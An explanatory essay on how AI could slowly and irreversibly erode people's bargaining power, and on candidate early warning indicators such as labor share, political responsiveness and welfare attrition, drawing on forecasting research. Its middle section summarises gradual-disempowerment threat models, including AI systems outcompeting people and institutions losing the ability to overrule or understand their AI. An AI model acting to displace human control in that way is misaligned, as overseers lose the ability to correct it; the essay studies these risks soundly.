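# Early warning indicators for slow, irreversible erosion of human bargaining power

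## What is human bargaining power, and how could it be lost for good?

Bargaining power, or leverage, is what people can obtain because others would be worse off without their work, taxes, votes or compliance (including military service). Employers and governments have usually had to offer something in return, such as wages, schools, pensions or a say in who governs. In 2025 several economists and AI researchers argued that artificial intelligence could remove much of this leverage, because employers and states that can use machines to do their work have less reason to offer anything. They expect the loss to be slow and fear it could become irreversible before people agree that it has happened.

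An early warning indicator here is a statistic that people can measure now and that would change early enough for them to act. Most candidates come from economics and political science, where scholars developed them for other purposes. Judging them requires a fairly exact idea of what bargaining power is, because it is easy to confuse with the things that usually accompany it.

### Leverage without income, and income without leverage

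An heir who lives on a large allowance from a family trust has a high income and high welfare, meaning that life goes well. But the heir can't withhold anything the trustees would miss, so the allowance lasts only as long as the trustees remain willing to pay it or a court makes them.

Farm hands at harvest time are close to the opposite. They may be poor and badly housed, but the crop rots within days if they all stop work. Their leverage belongs to the group, since the farmer can easily replace any one of them. If the law or mutual distrust keeps them from acting together, they will go on earning little, and it is a little hard to say how much leverage they have. It is probably best to say that they have leverage they cannot yet use.

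A voter in a rigged election has a formal right and not much else. The law entitles her to a ballot, and the result would be the same if she and everyone who agrees with her stayed at home. (Some regimes want a high turnout for show. Staying at home then costs the regime something, so she has a little leverage after all, though it comes from her compliance and has nothing to do with how she votes.)

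Nearly everything governments measure concerns income, welfare or formal rights. A country could therefore report rising incomes, decent benefits and an intact constitution, at least for a time, while its people gradually lost bargaining power.

### A bargain in numbers

Suppose an employer produces output worth 100 with a certain worker and 40 without her. If they cannot agree on pay, the worker has 10 to live on, from odd jobs or benefits. What each side has without an agreement, 40 for the employer and 10 for the worker, is its fallback. An agreement yields 100 − 40 − 10 = 50 more than no agreement, and economists call this gain the surplus. If the two sides split it equally, which is a standard simplifying assumption, the worker gets 10 + 25 = 35 and the employer gets 40 + 25 = 65.

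Now a machine comes on the market with which the employer could produce 80 alone. The worker is as good at her job as before, and output with her is still 100. But the surplus has shrunk to 100 − 80 − 10 = 10, and she gets 10 + 5 = 15. In general, as long as there is a surplus to split,

wage = ½ × (output + worker's fallback − employer's fallback),

so every rise of 1 in the employer's fallback takes one half from the wage. When that fallback reaches 90 the worker gets 10, which she would have had anyway, and beyond 90 the employer has no reason to hire her. Up to that point the employer need not even buy the machine. The option of buying it is enough to lower the wage, so a count of installed machines could miss the whole change.

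Strictly, only the part of the worker's wage above her fallback comes from leverage. That part falls from 25 to 5, a drop of 80 percent, while her wage falls by 57 percent. Wages and leverage can also move in opposite directions. If a new public benefit raises her fallback from 10 to 20 after the machine has arrived, she gets 20 instead of 15, but the surplus is zero and she has no leverage over the employer. She is better off, but she depends entirely on whoever pays the benefit.

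Early warning is difficult because nobody observes the fallbacks. The employer's fallback of 80 is what it would produce if the worker left, which remains hypothetical while she stays. Statisticians record her wage, whether 35 or 15. If her contract has two years to run when the machine appears, or if the employer hesitates to cut pay for fear of causing resentment, her wage will stay at 35 for some time after she has lost the leverage behind it. Wages also fall for temporary reasons. A recession that cuts output from 100 to 90, with the original fallbacks of 40 and 10, lowers the wage to 30, and the wage recovers when output does.

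The arithmetic applies only loosely to politics. A government's fallback is the revenue, soldiers and administration it would still have if citizens refused to cooperate, and there is no common unit for subtracting these. But the effect should go in the same direction, with citizens able to get less from a government the more it could do without their cooperation.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

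Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the slow version of this worry in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. The term means the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. A profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, breaks their argument into six claims, which are roughly as follows.

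1. Economies and governments, for all their failures, tend to serve human interests.
2. Several things keep them doing so: voting, consumer demand, and their reliance on human labor and thought.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on advanced AI will serve human interests less well.
4. AI systems may outcompete people for key roles, partly because they pursue the directions they get more ruthlessly, and this could worsen the drift.
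5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, since powerful economic actors have long influenced governments.
6. People could end up without influence over any of these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case the result could be extinction.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people worse once they stop relying on human labor. This claim does not follow from what comes before it. If votes, consumer spending and work all help to keep institutions serving people, then votes and spending might be enough after people lose the influence that comes from work. The argument needs a reason to think that the vote itself depends on people being useful. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, offers one in a podcast interview. He argues that democracy spread because countries competed with one another,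 and those that schooled their people and let them share in government ended up with stronger armies and richer economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. This is a large historical claim, and competition could have helped democracy spread even if democracy can survive without it.

The profile also sketches how the handover might happen, in an order that matters for any warning. The first adopters do well: a financial firm's AI outtrades its human rivals, and politicians with AI advisers win elections and keep voters happy. Competitors copy them. Later, a company board tries to overrule its AI's advice and the share price plummets, and officials discover that they don't understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Signs that the systems are drifting away from what is good for people might appear only after that. The obvious measures of performance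 would therefore mostly look good during the early phase.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion from the example of oil-rich states. They give two reasons why states, companies and large bureaucracies bother with ordinary people: people yield a return, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, through votes or a credible threat of revolt. A state that relies on taxing its people's incomes gains when it builds schools, roads and honest courts. A rentier state, which relies on income from a resource such as oil, gains much less from them and often neglects them, though not always, as Norway shows.

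In this account, AI resembles oil because it takes immense capital to develop and leaves control with a few owners. Once AI does most of the work, profits and tax revenue come from AI, and powerful actors lose their financial reason to invest in people. Laine made the core of this argument in an earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which says that AI that replaces labor weakens society's incentives to care about people while making existing powers more effective and entrenched. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) Drago and Laine expect the AI version of the curse to be stronger than the oil version because AI would weaken two restraints on rulers. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its rulers have some reason to develop the rest of the economy because they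 know the oil may run out.

In terms of the bargaining example, Drago and Laine describe a machine that improves the government's fallback as well as the employer's. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho argues that capital and labor have depended on each other throughout history. If AI and robots end that dependence, economic and political elites would gain an incentive to unwind reforms such as public education. They would have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that is often proposed as the answer to lost jobs. People would need leverage to secure that income, but they would already have lost it. Carvalho presents this scenario as a tail risk, not a forecast.

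### Objections and replies

One objection is that people would still have enough influence from sources other than their work. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that even though wages may vanish, people will still own capital, and capable AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems may push those wages down to the cost of running them. If it doesn't, governments can tax AI income at more than half and distribute the proceeds. Davidson grants that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so his argument supports the claim that humans as a whole would keep their influence, but gives little reason to think that most people would keep theirs.

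Dividends and tax-funded payments also arrive only because a state enforces the claim. Property already depends on the state today, but someone who loses her savings can still earn a wage, a fallback that someone living on dividends alone does not have. New technologies also tend to create new companies, so savers who hold shares in the old ones can miss much of the growth, even if nobody takes anything from them.

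Votes are the better answer, because a majority that can still vote can tax AI income and share it out, whatever has happened to wages. The arguments above don't prove that it would lose this power. Drago and Laine themselves hold that trustworthy democratic institutions can break the curse, and they cite Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Timing therefore seems to matter a good deal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies that lesson to a proposed tax on AI use, arguing that legislatures must pass it before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The objection therefore succeeds against the idea that people lose all their bargaining power as soon as they lose their jobs, but it leaves them depending more heavily on fewer sources of power.

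Davidson also objects that if AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues what the people in charge of it intend, it is hard to see how the heads of a few dominant states and AI companies could lose control. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. Power would probably become concentrated in their hands. Davidson can imagine all of humanity losing influence even with well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

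Defenders of the original argument can answer that formal power does not always remain real power. British tax officials still collect revenue in the King's name, though he has little say in how it is spent. But the example also weakens their case, because English kings gave up their powers after a civil war, an execution and a revolution, not through a gradual change that nobody noticed. On balance, Davidson's position seems stronger. But whether elites keep their power or lose it too, most people end up in much the same position, because neither the state nor employers need them any longer. The difference does matter when choosing indicators. A measure that compares the public's influence with that of elites could detect a concentration of power but miss a process in which elites were losing influence too.

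*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a different objection, from sociology. It argues that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck for rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička is surely right that people will resist, and their resistance could change or reverse the course of events. But a strike depends on leverage, and it hurts an employer whose fallback is 40 far more than one whose fallback is 80. Resistance can therefore prevent the loss if it comes early, but it becomes less likely to succeed the longer people wait.

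This bears on another of Davidson's arguments, that people can deal with a slow problem as it emerges, with better understanding and more capable AI to help. That is a reasonable policy for many slow problems. Here it assumes that people will recognise the erosion of their bargaining power while they can still respond, and the indicators have to show whether that is possible.

Losing bargaining power could still matter even if people lived well afterwards. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions of the loss could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society run by benevolent AI systems. Their comfort might last, but without bargaining power they would have no means of getting it back if it ended.

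### What "irreversible" means

People often call a change irreversible when they mean that it would be hard to undo. Jedlička uses the related term lock-in for choices that become difficult to reverse once established, because of sunk costs, settled routines and the need for many parties to move together. Railway gauges are an example, but even they can be changed. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible gauges, and its railways eventually adopted a single standard despite the expense.

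*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies a stricter test, calling disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Neither heavy dependence on AI nor a temporary handover of decisions meets this test. By the same standard, a loss of leverage is irreversible when people no longer have any realistic way to restore what they lost, and the point of no return is the moment when this becomes true.

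The word "realistically" excludes means that exist only in theory, such as a general strike by people whose work nobody needs. The words "open to them" exclude decisions that only the powerful can make. If the powerful later choose to share their power again, the public was still past the point of no return before that choice, because it could not have regained the power by its own means.

The worker whose wage fell to 15 may or may not be able to reverse her loss. Suppose first that she and her fellow workers can still outvote the machine's owners. They can tax its use at 40, which lowers the employer's fallback from 80 to 40 and raises her wage back to 35. The tax could deprive everyone of much that the machine offers, so it may be a poor idea, but it would reverse her loss. Now suppose that the government draws its revenue from the machine's owners, polices the streets with their products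 and disregards the workers' votes. Her loss is then irreversible. Her wage is 15 in both cases, so even prompt and accurate wage data cannot distinguish them.

Waiting does not settle whether a loss is permanent either. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out about collapsed civilisations, a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible, and a low estimated chance of recovery is only an estimate. But missing a permanent loss is more dangerous than wrongly declaring one. A government might stop needing its citizens before machines can do their jobs well. The point of no return would then pass while the wage was still 35, and a warning triggered by the first fall in wages would come too late.

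### Four candidate indicators

Kulveit and colleagues call for new metrics of human and AI influence, but four existing kinds of measurement could each partly stand in for the fallbacks that nobody can observe directly.

The labor share is the fraction of income or output that goes to workers as wages and benefits. In the example, it falls from 35 percent to 15 percent when the machine arrives. This fall is supposed to show that employers need workers less.

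Political responsiveness is how much a policy's chance of adoption rises with public support for it. If governments come to need their citizens' taxes, votes and service less, public support should have less influence on what they enact. Studies of responsiveness are meant to detect that change.

Welfare attrition is the loss of public support by people who still need or qualify for it, either because officials remove them from the rolls or because the payments lose real value. It is meant to show how a state treats people from whom it has little to gain. It also affects the bargain itself, because benefits are part of a worker's fallback. If her fallback drops from 10 to 0 while the employer's stays at 80, her wage falls from 15 to 10.

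Elite-preference divergence is a widening gap between what the powerful and the general public want from policy. It is supposed to show that elites no longer see their own fortunes as tied to everyone else's, for instance because they no longer need other people's children to be healthy and educated. Because it concerns what the powerful want before they act, it might change earlier than the other indicators. It might also change for reasons unrelated to bargaining power, since rich and poor can come to disagree more about a policy without the poor losing any influence over it.

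## What makes an indicator an early warning?

A statistic may follow bargaining power closely and still fail as a warning, either because it changes too late or because it changes just as often when nothing is wrong. Economists trying to predict recessions and financial crises have struggled with both problems for decades. Their record is probably the best guide to how well labor share, political responsiveness and the other candidate indicators could work, although those economists had the advantage of many past crises to learn from.

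### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before an event, a coincident indicator changes during it, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Building permits usually fall before a recession, output falls during it, and long-term unemployment often keeps rising after it ends.

Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the event it is compared with. In the bargaining example, the wage of a worker with two years left on her contract falls two years after she loses her leverage. But if she and her fellow workers can still vote to tax the machine until ten years after it arrives, her wage falls eight years before the point of no return. A lagging indicator of lost leverage can therefore be a leading indicator of permanent loss, and its value as a warning depends on the time left before the point of no return.

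The Sahm rule is a respected recession indicator that gives almost no advance warning. According to The Hamilton Project, a policy group, it signals a recession when the three-month average of US unemployment rises at least 0.50 percentage points above its low in the previous 12 months. Atkinson's *Rising unemployment does not mean recession is inevitable* examined the rule's record using unemployment figures as the government first published them. It found that in every recession, output growth had already slowed to near zero or turned negative by the quarter in which unemployment crossed the threshold. The rule also gave false alarms in November 1959 and November 1976.

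In August 2024, a weak jobs report for July triggered the rule again. Claudia Sahm, the economist who devised it, said that this time could be different (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). Output was growing and layoffs were stable, so slow hiring explained more of the rise in unemployment than usual. The Congressional Research Service cautioned in *The Sahm Rule Trigger* that the rule is based on a pattern in a small number of past recessions, not on a theory. No recession followed, but the signal did reflect some real weakness. In *A Year With No Jobs*, Sahm wrote that revised figures would show notably weaker employment in the summer and fall of 2024 than first reported. By December 3, 2026, the rule stood at 0.00 (EconoTimes, 2026, *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3*).

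A rule of this kind would also miss a slow loss. It covers only the past 12 months, so unemployment could rise by 0.4 points a year for ten years, 4 points in all, without triggering it. Sahm raised a related concern with Fortune (2026), that policymakers who watch only for the technical signs of a recession may overlook people who cannot find work because hiring is low. An alarm for gradual disempowerment would need a much longer comparison period. Over a longer period, though, more things unrelated to leverage change, such as the age of the population or the way statisticians define a job.

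### How ten years of warning can disappear

Lead time is the time between an indicator's signal and the point of no return. People cannot use all of it, because they have to obtain the data, satisfy themselves that the signal is real and then do something about it:

usable lead time = lead time − time to publish the data − time to confirm the signal − time to act.

Suppose a government begins to disregard public opinion ten years before the point of no return. Researchers try to detect this by comparing what people want with what the legislature enacts. They need proposals from five years, because a single year supplies too few to distinguish a real decline from chance, and they must wait four years to see whether a given proposal becomes law. They therefore learn the last outcome after nine years, and the legislature needs another three to pass a remedy. The usable lead time is 10 − 5 −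 4 − 3 = −2 years, so the remedy arrives two years too late even though the indicator changed a decade early.

Researchers could confirm the signal sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but they would then raise more false alarms. The time needed to act may be easier to shorten, and Sahm devised her rule for this purpose. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, she proposed that the government automatically send everyone a payment once unemployment crossed the rule's threshold, with the total set at 0.7 percent of GDP. Legislators would settle the amounts and administrative details before a recession. This matters because in 2008 the US tax agency estimated that it would need 60 days just to program its computers after lawmakers had settled the details. Sahm also described a weaker version, in which Congress prepares the payments in advance but votes on whether to send them.

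If legislators in the example had passed such a law beforehand, the usable lead time would be about one year instead of minus two. But they would have to agree on a remedy for a problem that many of them might not believe in. The three-year figure is also optimistic if the warning is correct, because a government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to act quickly for them.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

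An alarm is a hit if a lasting loss follows and a false alarm if none does. A lasting loss with no alarm before it is a missed alarm. How often each occurs depends on the indicator and on the base rate, meaning how common lasting losses are.

Suppose a lasting loss of leverage occurs in 5 percent of 1,000 cases, such as countries observed over some period. An indicator signals in 80 percent of the cases with a loss and in 20 percent of the cases without one.

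| | Lasting loss | No lasting loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms are right, or about 17 percent. Writing *b* for the base rate, *h* for the share of losses caught and *f* for the share of other cases in which the indicator signals anyway, the general formula is

chance that an alarm is right = *bh* ÷ [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

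The estimated chance of a loss after an alarm is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or 0.17. The indicator is still informative, since an alarm raises the estimated chance from 5 to 17 percent and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1.3 percent.

Most indicators are continuous, so someone has to choose how large a change counts as an alarm. With a stricter threshold, the indicator might catch only 25 of the 50 losses and raise false alarms in 38 of the other 950 cases. About 40 percent of alarms would be right, but half of the losses would come without warning. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of events caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Moving the threshold only selects a different point on this curve, so catching more events at the same false-alarm rate requires a better indicator.

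The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The looser threshold gives nearly five false alarms for every hit, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of preventing one lasting loss outweighs the harm of about five needless responses. That seems plausible when the response is cheap and easy to reverse, such as commissioning better data. It is much less obvious when the response is a heavy tax on useful machines. This calculation also leaves out the risk that people will stop responding after enough false alarms.

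### The record in finance and politics

Currency crises have given economists a good deal of practice. In 1998 Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, proposed what economists now call the signals approach. They defined a crisis as an extreme combination of a falling currency and shrinking foreign reserves, and followed 15 monthly indicators for signs of one within the next 24 months. Each indicator signals when it enters the extreme part of its usual range in that country, for example the top 10 percent. To choose the cutoff, they minimised the noise-to-signal ratio, which is *f* ÷ *h* in the notation above. (In the example with 1,000 cases it is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A ratio of 1 means that the indicator is worthless.)

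Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested how well the method would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997. They estimated it on 23 countries using data up to April 1995, combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis, and applied it to the months that followed. They stopped at April 1995 because a forecaster in April 1997 could not yet know whether any later signal had been right. The table gives their results for two thresholds. A pre-crisis month is one followed by a crisis within 24 months.

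| Period | Alarm if estimated chance of crisis exceeds | Pre-crisis months caught | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to April 1995 (used to build the model) | 50% | 9% | 44% |
| 1970 to April 1995 (used to build the model) | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| May 1995 to December 1996 (new data) | 50% | 4% | 17% |
| May 1995 to December 1996 (new data) | 25% | 25% | 63% |

The 17 percent figure is based on only six alarms. At the lower threshold, 37 percent of alarms in the new data were right, compared with 27 percent if one had predicted a crisis every month. The model therefore did better than guessing, unlike two rival models that Berg and Pattillo tested. When they repeated the original analysis, they found only 8 of the 15 indicators informative, whereas Kaminsky and colleagues had found 12. Fitting a model to known crises is much easier than forecasting new ones.

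An indicator can also score well on one measure and poorly on another. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, applied the signals approach to 28 countries and found that an overvalued exchange rate had the best noise-to-signal ratio of all the indicators but ranked fifteenth by the share of crises it caught. It signalled for long periods before some crises and not at all before many others. The International Monetary Fund began tracking several warning models in 1999, and Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, called the results mixed. One model with a long horizon did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly.

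Even a good indicator gives less reliable warnings when the event is rare. In *Early Warning System*, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) compared 87 currency crises with 29 banking crises. A signal from the exchange rate raised the chance of a currency crisis from 27 to 62 percent, but the chance of a banking crisis only from 10 to 24 percent. The indicator was somewhat noisier for banking crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.35 instead of 0.22, but most of the gap between 62 and 24 percent comes from their lower base rate. Had the indicator been equally accurate for both, a signal would have raised the chance of a banking crisis only to about 33 percent.

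Forecasts of political instability are closer to the subject of lost bargaining power because they include the breakdown of democracies. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) covers civil wars and democratic reversals between 1955 and 2003. Its model used only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. The model was over 80 percent accurate at distinguishing between countries that were two years away from instability and countries that stayed stable.

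This is a strong result, but most of the model's alarms could still be false. Goldstone and colleagues compared each outbreak with a few stable countries, whereas a forecaster has to watch every country every year. If instability begins in, say, 2 percent of country-years, and the model is right 80 percent of the time for both stable countries and those about to become unstable, only about one alarm in thirteen is correct. The variables also change slowly, so they are better for identifying fragile countries than for predicting when instability will begin. Two years' warning would also be too short for the legislature in the earlier example.

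### Slow recovery as a warning sign

All these methods are based on past crises, but ecologists and climate scientists have proposed one that seems not to need them. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes how many systems recover from shocks more slowly as they approach a tipping point, which is called critical slowing down. A healthy lake soon clears after a burst of fertiliser. As the lake nears the point at which it turns permanently murky, the forces that restore it weaken, and it takes longer to clear after each burst.

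A simple model shows what this does to the data. Let a system's distance from its normal state follow

next year's distance = *a* × this year's distance + new shock,

where *a* is the fraction of a disturbance that survives from one year to the next. When *a* is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after a year. When *a* is 0.9, that takes more than six years. Successive observations then resemble each other more closely, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation. The variance, a measure of how widely the system fluctuates, also rises. It equals the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − *a*²), so it roughly quadruples as *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, although the shocks themselves are no larger.

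If societies behaved like this, researchers could look for slower recovery in wages or political responsiveness without ever having seen a permanent loss. For example, they could check whether the labor share takes longer to return to normal after each recession.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how reliable early warning signs are under favourable conditions. They used data from a simulated population heading for collapse (40 observations), water fleas in a laboratory tank (16) and an ice-core record of a past glaciation (121). For each dataset, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, then simulated both 500 times to test how well the warning signs told them apart. With false alarms held to 5 percent, rising variance detected 25 percent of approaching transitions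 for the simulated population and about 5 percent for the other two, which is no better than chance. Detecting 90 percent of transitions raised the false alarm rate in stable runs to 49, 81 and 93 percent respectively.

Comparing how well the two models fitted the data worked better. At the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, this method detected 61 percent of transitions for the simulated population, 34 percent for the water fleas and 100 percent for the ice core. However, the ice core was the longest series, and the simulations assumed that one of the two models was true.

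These conditions are hard to meet in social data. An annual series that began in 1950 has fewer than 80 points, and surveys that ask the same political question every year are often much shorter. Wars, pandemics and changes in definitions can increase the variance even when resilience hasn't fallen. More importantly, the method only works for a system that keeps returning to a stable state until it nears a tipping point, and leverage might decline smoothly with no stable state to return to. Critical slowing down is therefore a poor main alarm, though it could be worth testing on long monthly series.

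### No permanent loss to test against

Humanity has never permanently lost its leverage, so nobody can measure what share of such losses an indicator catches. The base rate is also unknown, and the 5 percent used above is only an illustration. Even the false-alarm rate is uncertain. If the labor share fell 20 years ago and people still have leverage today, the fall may have been a false alarm or an early sign of a loss that is not yet complete.

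Researchers can test indicators only on partial analogues, such as groups that lost leverage while the rest of society kept it. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations whose conditions never worsened and picked out 266 that had collapsed by chance. These were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, because a chance run of bad years resembles a gradual decline. Someone who studied only the collapses would wrongly conclude that the warning signs had detected a deteriorating environment. A fair test on historical analogues must therefore include groups that showed the same signs and kept their leverage.

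Berg and Pattillo note that authorities who respond to a signal may prevent the crisis, so an indicator that worked at first may then appear to stop working. Similarly, if a warning that people were losing bargaining power led them to protect it, the warning would look much like a false alarm.

Without a known base rate, people can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same signal. With the earlier indicator, which catches 80 percent of losses and signals in 20 percent of other cases, someone who thought the chance of permanent loss was 1 percent should raise it to about 4 percent after an alarm, while someone who began at 30 percent should raise it to about 63 percent. Both would also have to trust the 80 and 20 percent figures, which could themselves come only from analogues or theory.

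## Does a falling labor share mean that workers have lost leverage?

Of the four candidate indicators, the labor share is the easiest to follow. The US government publishes it every quarter, with figures going back to 1947, and in 2026 it fell to its lowest level on record. If the warning threshold were a record low, the labor share would have crossed it. Before acting on that warning, people would want to know how much of the fall comes from how statisticians measure the labor share, and whether the rest happened because employers need workers less.

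### How statisticians compute the labor share

Statisticians calculate a sector's labor share by dividing what its employers pay for labor by its output at current prices, as the St. Louis Fed's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2025) explains. Output means value added, which is a business's sales minus what it buys from other businesses.

Employees' pay is recorded, but statisticians have to make choices about almost everything else in the labor share. Suppose that businesses add 100 of value in a year. They pay their employees 54, and self-employed people earn another 10. A plumber who works for herself earns partly from her labor and partly from her van and tools, and her accounts don't separate the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the US figures, assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees do. If the self-employed work a ninth as many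 hours in total as employees, 6 of their 10 counts as labor income and the labor share is 60 percent.

Housing is a separate problem because national accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves. This notional rent counts as output, but almost nobody earns a wage from it, so including it lowers the labor share.

Counting intellectual property, such as software and research, as an investment also lowers the measured labor share. Suppose employees spend a year writing software for their company's own use. Statisticians used to treat this as a running cost, but they now treat it as an investment, like building a warehouse. This adds to output and profits but not to pay. Subtracting depreciation has the opposite effect and raises the labor share. Machines wear out and software becomes obsolete, and if companies must spend 15 a year on replacements, only 85 of the original 100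 is available as income.

| Method | Labor income | Output | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay only | 54 | 100 | 54% |
| Self-employed assumed to earn employees' hourly pay | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| All self-employed income counted as labor income | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| Second row, plus 10 of housing rent | 60 | 110 | 55% |
| Second row, plus 10 of software made in-house | 60 | 110 | 55% |
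| Second row, minus 15 of depreciation | 60 | 85 | 71% |

No one's bargaining power changes across the six rows. If statisticians always used one method, the level of the labor share would hardly matter, but its trend could still mislead whenever housing, software or depreciation grew faster than the rest of the economy.

The headline US labor share series covers the nonfarm business sector, which produces roughly three quarters of GDP. It leaves out farms, government, most nonprofits and owner-occupied homes. The series uses the hourly-pay assumption for the self-employed, counts software as investment and does not subtract depreciation.

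The headline labor share doesn't cover the whole economy, but news reports often describe it as if it did. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) and *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) both call it a share of GDP, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) calls it a share of national income. A separate statistic, employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income, does cover the whole economy. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which it is below half. The headline share was 52.8 percent a quarter earlier, so a reader who confused the two series would wrongly conclude that workers had lost about three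 percentage points in three months.

### The record

Phillips reports a headline labor share of 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, and Crosby cites 63.9 percent at the start of 2000, so most of the fall has come since then. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dated the start of the fall to 2001 in a speech summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The share mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent after 2010, then dropped to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 percent in the second, the lowest on record according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

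About half of the fall in the labor share since 2017 came in a single year. The St. Louis Fed's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives the series as an index with 2017 set to 100, and the index fell from 96.7 to 93.5 in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The share itself was about 56.5 percent in 2017, 54.7 percent in mid-2025 and 52.9 percent a year later (BLS has since revised the last figure to 52.8).

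Productivity figures indicate what happened next. BLS divides hourly compensation by productivity to get the unit labor cost, which is what businesses pay for labor per unit of output. Dividing again by the price of that output gives the labor share:

labor share = unit labor cost ÷ price of output.

Unit labor costs fell at an annual rate of 2.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026). The labor share therefore fell again unless businesses' prices fell even faster. The share would be about 52.5 percent if prices were flat and about 52.3 percent if they were rising by 2 percent a year.

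The labor share has fallen in other countries too, at least in the unadjusted figures. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) examined 59 countries with at least 15 years of data and found a downward trend in 42. The International Labour Organization's September 2024 update to its *World Employment and Social Outlook* estimated that workers' share of global income fell from 53.9 percent in 2004 to 52.3 percent in 2024, a much smaller decline than the American one.

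### Is the decline real?

Economists have offered several reasons to discount the decline, and some of them account for part of it. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributes about a third of the fall in the headline series over the previous 25 years to the assumption about self-employed people's hourly pay. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan, Zidar and colleagues, 2022) attributes about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017 to American business owners switching to a legal form that lets them take what used to be their salary as profit, which lowers their taxes but doesn't change their leverage. The two estimates concern different measures, so they can't be added.

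*Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) attributes the entire decline in the US labor share to the growth of intellectual property and the decision to credit all the income from it to capital. US statisticians began to count software as investment in 1999, did the same for research and artistic originals such as films in 2013, and revised the earlier figures to match. When Koh and colleagues reversed these changes, the long decline disappeared. They consider it an extreme assumption that all the income from intellectual property goes to capital, because some of it may go to the people who create the software.

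The arithmetic is sound, but that doesn't make the older method a better guide to leverage. Suppose a company with an output of 100 used to pay 60 to the people who made its product. It now pays them 50 and pays another 10 to engineers who write software for it to keep. By the older method, the labor share is 60 percent in both cases. By the newer one, it falls to about 55 percent, because the software, worth 10, is counted as additional output. The older method misses the fall in production workers' pay, while the newer one shows a decline even though workers as a whole are paid as much as before. Bargaining power depends on whether the software lets the company manage without the production workers next year, which neither method measures.

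The net labor share, which is calculated after subtracting depreciation from output, offers a partial check on whether anyone gained from a fall in the gross share. Software becomes obsolete quickly, so some new code only replaces old code. If a company produces 110 a year, including 10 of replacement code, and pays 60 in wages, its gross labor share is about 55 percent but its net share is 60 percent. *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?* (Bridgman 2018) found that the net labor share in the United States had fallen less than the gross share. Some of the gross decline therefore came from output that went to replacing equipment and code, which did not enrich anyone.

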